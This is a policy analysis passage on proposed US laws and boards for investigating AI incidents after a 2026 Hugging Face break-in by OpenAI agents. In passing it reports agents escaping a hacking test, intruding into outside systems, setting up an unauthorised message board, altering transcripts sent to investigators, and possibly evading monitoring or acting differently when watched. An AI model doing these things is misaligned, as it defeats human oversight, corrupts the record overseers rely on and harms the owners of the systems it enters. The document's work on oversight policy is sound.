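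The Hugging Face break-in revived interest in investigating AI incidents. Within four months of OpenAI's admission in July 2026, members of Congress had proposed two boards to do this, and researchers had put forward their own plans. Other members wanted to give federal departments direct power over AI developers. None of these bills had become law by early December.

### Boards, an agency and a database

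In September, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called in The Guardian for a new federal agency to investigate AI companies, according to Common Dreams. They cited METR's report on the attack. The report's gaps also support their case, because OpenAI had excluded the effectiveness of its own safeguards from the inquiry.

On 24 September, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill closest to the NTSB model. It would create a five-member Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would have its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts, according to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson,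 2026). It would work separately from regulators and would not assign legal fault.

Markey's bill might not cover the Hugging Face hack that prompted it. According to Johnson, the board would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. Because Hugging Face is a private company, the board would have to show that the company counts as critical infrastructure. The US government treats information technology as a critical sector, but a company resisting a subpoena could dispute whether a site for sharing AI models belongs in it. The board could also examine hacks that someone "narrowly averted", but nobody averted the one at Hugging Face.

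In November, during a run of failures at organisations including Microsoft and the FAA, lawmakers from both parties proposed another cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). They also proposed safeguards for the AI agents that federal agencies use. Congress never passed the 2023 bill to put the Cyber Safety Review Board into law, so bipartisan support could matter more to such a board's chances than the details of its powers.

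Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would rely on voluntary reports. He introduced it on 21 July, the day OpenAI acknowledged its models' role in the attack. It had no cosponsors when AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) listed it. The bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would create an AI Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The board would write technical tests and best practices, not investigate incidents.

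NIST would run a public database of AI incidents. Companies, public bodies, researchers and civil society groups could send it information, and its director would decide which incidents to include and identify their causes. The director would have no subpoena power and would need to consult the developer before publishing anything about a safety incident. If a developer withheld its logs, NIST would have to work out the cause from what others had sent.

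Warner's definition of a safety incident covers any event that "materially increases the risk" that an AI system will endanger life, health, property or the environment, even if nobody is hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would probably qualify, but OpenAI would not have had to report it.

The bill does impose one strict duty on developers. They would have to give the National Security Agency access to any frontier model, including its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), at least 21 days before releasing it. A frontier model is one good enough at dangerous tasks to pose a serious national risk. A developer that didn't comply within seven days of a warning would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. But the duty applies only to models that a developer plans to release, and OpenAI did not intend to release the main model in the attack. A developer could therefore avoid a fine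 even if it kept quiet about an unreleased model that had escaped.

Zaheed Kara's policy brief for GovAI, a research organisation, covers more of the process than Warner's bill. In GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, he recommends that governments:

- make developers report near misses as well as harm
- include incidents during training, evaluation and a company's internal use
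- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases
- make it easier to tell whose agent was responsible
- specify what data developers must preserve
- test "safe harbour" arrangements, which would protect companies that report early and candidly from some legal consequences
- make developers plan fixes, check that they carry them out and share the lessons with the industry

In this table, the entries for Markey's bill follow Johnson's report of it.

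| | NTSB | Markey's board | Warner's bill | GovAI's brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Every civil aviation accident and selected others | Hacks by AI agents affecting federal systems or critical infrastructure, and near misses | Events that materially increase a risk | Serious incidents and near misses |
| Duty to report | Aircraft operators report to the board; car makers report to NHTSA | None described | None | Yes |
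| Duty to preserve evidence | Aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records | None described | None | Yes, for specified data |
| Access to evidence | Subpoenas, inspections and tests | Subpoenas for witnesses | Whatever people submit | Compulsory independent investigation |
| Publication | Reports and a public docket | Not described | Public database that anonymises those affected | Lessons shared across the industry |
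| Duty to reply | The Department of Transportation only | None described | None | Developers must plan fixes |
| Power to order changes | None | None described | None after an incident | Follow-up to ensure that developers carry out their plans |
| Protection from lawsuits | Damages suits cannot use the board's reports | No finding of fault or liability | Reports stay out of public records requests, but companies get no immunity | Trial safe harbours |

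Kara's last recommendation would go beyond the NTSB's powers, because a developer would have to produce a plan and someone would check progress on it. It would still matter who approved the plan, because a developer could carry out a weak plan in full.

Reporting under Warner's bill would be voluntary, and the bill's limited legal protections might discourage companies from doing it. A company that shares an incident report would not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection. But the bill's ban on lawsuits covers only a separate pilot programme, in which the government and AI companies would share intelligence about foreign threats.

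States could also investigate incidents. The Aspen Policy Academy, a policy training organization, has written a framework for a Utah state office to use when an AI tool makes a mistake or causes harm, according to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* The framework could suit investigations of a faulty chatbot or benefits system. A state office would find it much harder to investigate an AI system's escape from a developer's laboratory in another state.

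### How an investigator would find out

A board can investigate only the incidents it learns about. Several laws and bills require developers to report incidents, but to a government body rather than an independent investigator.

| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Normally 15 days after discovery | In force since January 2026 |
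| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay | In force |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents | Seven days after discovery | Introduced in the House |

According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the maximum fine for a first violation of New York's law is $1 million. The law applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the deadline may matter more to them than the fine.

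California's law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face because nobody died or was injured. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly in some respects, including serious harm to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, as well as death and serious harm to health. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but this doesn't prove that it had to. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* casts doubt on whether the duty reliably covers such events. It would be hard to call the break-in irreversible, and lawyers would have to determine whether stolen access amounts to serious harm to property.

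Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wants US developers to report AI incidents to the Department of Commerce (Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*). His bill covers attempts by models to evade human oversight, according to PYMNTS, so it should have applied to the Hugging Face attack. In the most serious cases, the department would have 48 hours to inform Congress.

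A short reporting deadline helps little if the developer doesn't know what its agents have done. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the government's social services agency. Johnson reported that OpenAI learned of this in August, and Australia's prime minister said that the company did not notify him until 10 September, in a message to a general government inbox. A seven-day reporting period would not have started until August. Ford had a similar problem when it learned of the San Antonio crash from an internet forum. Moran's bill also requires the report to go to the US Department of Commerce, so it would not by itself ensure that the victim was told.

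Kara's proposal to cover near misses would give investigators warnings before anyone was harmed. The NTSB investigated the Airbus that almost landed on a taxiway in San Francisco, even though the plane hit nothing. AI near misses are harder to define. Requiring developers to report every command that a test environment blocked could flood the government with routine events, but a rule limited to near-catastrophes could have left out the unauthorised message board that an OpenAI team noticed in May. One workable threshold might be an agent getting past a safeguard that the developer was relying on, whether or not the agent reached anyone else's computer.

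An investigator also needs records that the agents have not altered. Agents had altered some of the transcripts METR received. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a proposal by Representative Josh Gottheimer that would give NIST a year after the bill became law to write standards for organisations using AI agents, including tamper-proof logs of what the agents do. Organisations would also keep a continuous inventory of their agents, which could help an investigator work out whose agent had entered a victim's system, something Hugging Face did not know when it had to announce its intrusion.

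### Bills that would let a department give orders

In July 2026, Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order leading AI companies to slow or shut down models that the government considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would have to report incidents and build the technical means to carry out these orders. The response could range from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*).

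The bill would generally cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu. A shutdown order could stop an escaped agent but wouldn't reveal how it got out. The bill would give the power to order shutdowns to the department that dismissed the Cyber Safety Review Board partway through an investigation.

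The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same month by Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would rely on regular inspection. Its requirements would vary with a model's risk, and the largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks and submit to independent audits (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*). The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that Trahan and Obernolte took the bill from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. An auditor who returned regularly could check whether a developer was still following its new safety rules, which METR's short inquiry could not do.

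In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on model containment to the FRONTIER Act, and pressed for a committee vote in September (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Such language could make a lesson from the Hugging Face attack a legal duty, so that an investigator would not have to persuade each company to adopt it.

The FRONTIER Act would also override state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post on the bill. The sponsors named SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws it would displace. The Illinois law will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). According to the LessWrong post, if a court struck down the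 federal transparency duties, the ban on similar state laws would remain. Developers could then have no duty to report under either federal or state law.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would go furthest, banning superintelligence and creating a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett (2026), *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The department would give an investigator a regulator to turn to, but creating it would depend on passing a much more contentious ban.

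In December, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that AI bills were still in committee. A new Congress convenes in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill, according to a Semafor report cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

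The White House has steadily opposed regulating AI, although seven of the 26 founding members of a new House AI safety caucus are Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). At a House hearing on 2 December, Democrats signalled that they would investigate AI companies and seek new rules, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Members at the hearing indicated that those laws might be enough (White, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*). California's lawsuit against OpenAI will partly test that view, but even if it succeeds, other developers may not learn how to prevent another escape.

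### When a developer says no

Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a hacking test and enters another company's network. An investigation board finds that the developer checked its containment only once, with an older and weaker model. The board recommends repeating the check with the developer's strongest model before every hacking test. The developer refuses because each check would take three days and it believes its monitoring would catch an escape.

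#### The board can only recommend

The developer doesn't have to answer the letter. The board can publish an unfavourable rating, which customers and insurers might notice, and it can testify to Congress. The NTSB waited 29 months before it rated Tesla's silence unacceptable. An AI board could set itself a limit of 30 days, but the developer could still run its next test the next day. If another agent escaped, the board could cite its earlier warning and recommend the same check again.

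#### The developer must reply in public

The law could instead give the developer 30 days to accept the recommendation, accept part of it or refuse it with detailed reasons. The Secretary of Transportation has a similar duty to respond within 90 days. To refuse, the developer would have to state that a check takes three days and that it relies on monitoring. A competitor might then reveal that it runs the same check overnight, or outside researchers might show that agents can switch the monitoring off.

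If the developer promised in its reply to run the checks and didn't, a state attorney general might also sue it for misleading the public, as California has sued OpenAI. But an honest refusal would satisfy the law. NHTSA gave the NTSB detailed reasons for refusing to develop a way to check limits on where Level 2 systems run, and the safeguard was still missing years later. A public reply is most useful when a company's reasons are weak and someone with influence over the company reads them.

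#### A regulator must decide

In the third version, the developer's refusal goes to a regulator, which has 60 days to order the checks, order something else that achieves the same aim, or decline and publish its reasons. The regulator can ask for evidence about the three-day delay and consult other developers. If it orders the checks, the developer must run them or go to court. The whole process takes 90 days from the recommendation.

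The regulator could side with the developer, as NHTSA initially did with Tesla. But it would have to decide within 60 days, whereas the FAA could spend months "evaluating" the recommendations it received after the Washington collision. The regulator might miss that deadline, as NHTSA has with its rule on drunk-driving technology, which is already two years late. A court could then order the regulator to decide, though usually not what to decide, and getting that order could take longer than the original 60 days.

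Congress could write a default into the law, so that the recommendation took effect temporarily if the regulator missed its deadline. It did this in its 1984 amendments to hazardous waste law, which automatically banned the land disposal of certain untreated wastes if the Environmental Protection Agency did not set treatment standards in time. For AI, a default would give developers a reason to give the regulator evidence quickly. But it would also make them follow an untested recommendation because the regulator was late. If the check proved impractical, they might stop running the hacking tests, which are also how they find out whether a model is dangerous.

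The third version needs a regulator with authority over developers' internal tests, which the United States doesn't have. The European Union comes closer. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that providers change the most capable models or withdraw them from the market. It can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, GovAI notes that the EU's reporting rules do not require an independent outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons among developers. Markey's proposal would create an investigator, but no regulator to act on its findings.

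### Should the investigator give the orders?

If Congress doesn't want a new AI regulator, it could give the investigator the power to order changes. This would cost less than creating two agencies. It would also be faster, because the people who had just spent weeks studying a failure could order the remedy without first explaining it to another agency.

In July 2026, OpenAI resumed its tests after the security incident of 5 July. An investigator with the power to suspend the tests quickly might have prevented at least some of the attack. But it would first have had to hear about the incident, and then understand it sooner than the company's own leaders did.

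The main objection is that engineers may be less candid with an investigator who can close their project. Computer logs reduce this problem, because METR could read what agents had done without having to ask staff. But while logs might show that an OpenAI team saw the message board in May, only staff can explain why the warning never reached the people handling the July incident.

To feel safe, those witnesses need a legal limit on how others can use their testimony. Limiting a federal board to recommendations would not be enough, because Alabama, which has demanded the names of OpenAI workers who raised safety concerns, would still have the same powers. Congress could bar courts from using the board's interviews in civil suits while leaving the underlying logs available. A broader safe harbour would encourage companies to say more, but it might also prevent a victim like Hugging Face from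 recovering its losses.

Letting investigators order changes would also create problems with trade secrets. An investigator may need a model's weights, its training methods and details of the company's defences. If it only makes recommendations, it can describe the lesson in general terms and keep the rest confidential. If it orders a costly change, the developer can challenge the order in court, and the investigator must show its evidence to the judge and the developer's lawyers. Courts can protect secrets, but the public might then see little of the reasoning behind an order that affects a widely used product. Publishing details of a security weakness can also help attackers, which isn't a risk with the design of a steering-wheel sensor.

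Investigators may also be poor judges of a remedy's overall drawbacks, as with the idea of requiring separate aircraft seats for infants. An AI investigator might demand a long pause in hacking tests after an escape, leaving the company less able to find dangerous abilities in its next model. A regulator can make the same mistake, but it normally has to consult the public and defend its estimate of the drawbacks.

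Companies would try harder to influence an investigator that could issue orders, because it could cost them far more. AI expertise is concentrated in the companies under investigation, so the board would often hire people who had worked for them or hoped to work for them. An investigator without powers is under a different pressure, which METR acknowledged, because it needs companies to keep inviting it in. Subpoena power would remove that pressure, and companies would have less reason to lobby the investigator than if it could issue orders.

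These arguments favour giving the investigator a limited power to order a developer to preserve evidence and suspend a particular test for perhaps two weeks, with a quick appeal to a judge. A suspension would require evidence of continuing danger, such as an agent still active outside its test environment. A regulator would decide on any permanent change. A short suspension would do a developer relatively little harm if the investigator was wrong, so the law could allow it on weaker evidence than a permanent order. The power would still make some engineers more guarded, but mainly during an emergency, when stopping the harm matters more than getting a full explanation.

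Without a regulator, permanent changes under this arrangement would depend on persuasion or a new law. Congress could fill the gap by giving NIST or another existing agency authority over containment alone. This would be a smaller step than creating Sanders's department, and it would target the failure seen in the incidents. But NIST mainly writes standards and has little experience enforcing them against companies, so it would need new staff as well as a new law.

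### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

#### The product changes during the investigation

The NTSB's timetable is already slow for car software and would suit AI models even less, because a developer may replace a model several times before the final report appears. An AI board could publish an early account of what happened within weeks, as METR did, and take longer to examine the company's decisions, since weaknesses in management last longer than any one model. For example, the NTSB's criticism of Uber for having no safety department would have applied equally to the next version of Uber's software.

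#### There are few companies to watch

Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so an investigator could keep in regular contact with each one and learn how its systems work before an accident happens. If one refused to cooperate, the other developers would quickly notice.

But a small industry makes confidential reporting harder. Warner's database would have to anonymise those affected by an incident, but a description of an unusual test that is detailed enough to teach other developers much might also identify the developer to anyone who follows the field. Independent experts are also scarce. Rival companies could help, as they did when the Cyber Safety Review Board assessed Microsoft, but they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

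#### Investigators can rerun the incident

Nobody can repeat a fatal crash with the same driver, but an AI investigator could rerun the same test hundreds of times with copies of the same model, change one safeguard and count how often the copies escape. This could measure how much a recommended change reduces the risk, which the NTSB never had a way to do for Autopilot. A developer would then find it harder to dismiss the recommendation as speculation.

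Reproducing a rare failure would take many runs. If agents escape in one run out of 1,000, an investigator who tries 100 runs has about a 90% chance of seeing no escape, and would need roughly 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The model may also behave differently if it detects the reconstruction. The test environment would have to be secure enough to keep the investigation from causing a second incident.

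The investigator would also need the model itself, and METR did not have the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Developers would therefore need to keep the exact version of the model, its instructions, its software tools and a copy of the test environment, as well as logs, and a court would need the power to make them provide access. Kara's recommendation that governments specify what developers must preserve could cover all of this material. Markey's subpoenas for witnesses would help investigators question the people who ran the test, but investigators couldn't rerun it without the model.
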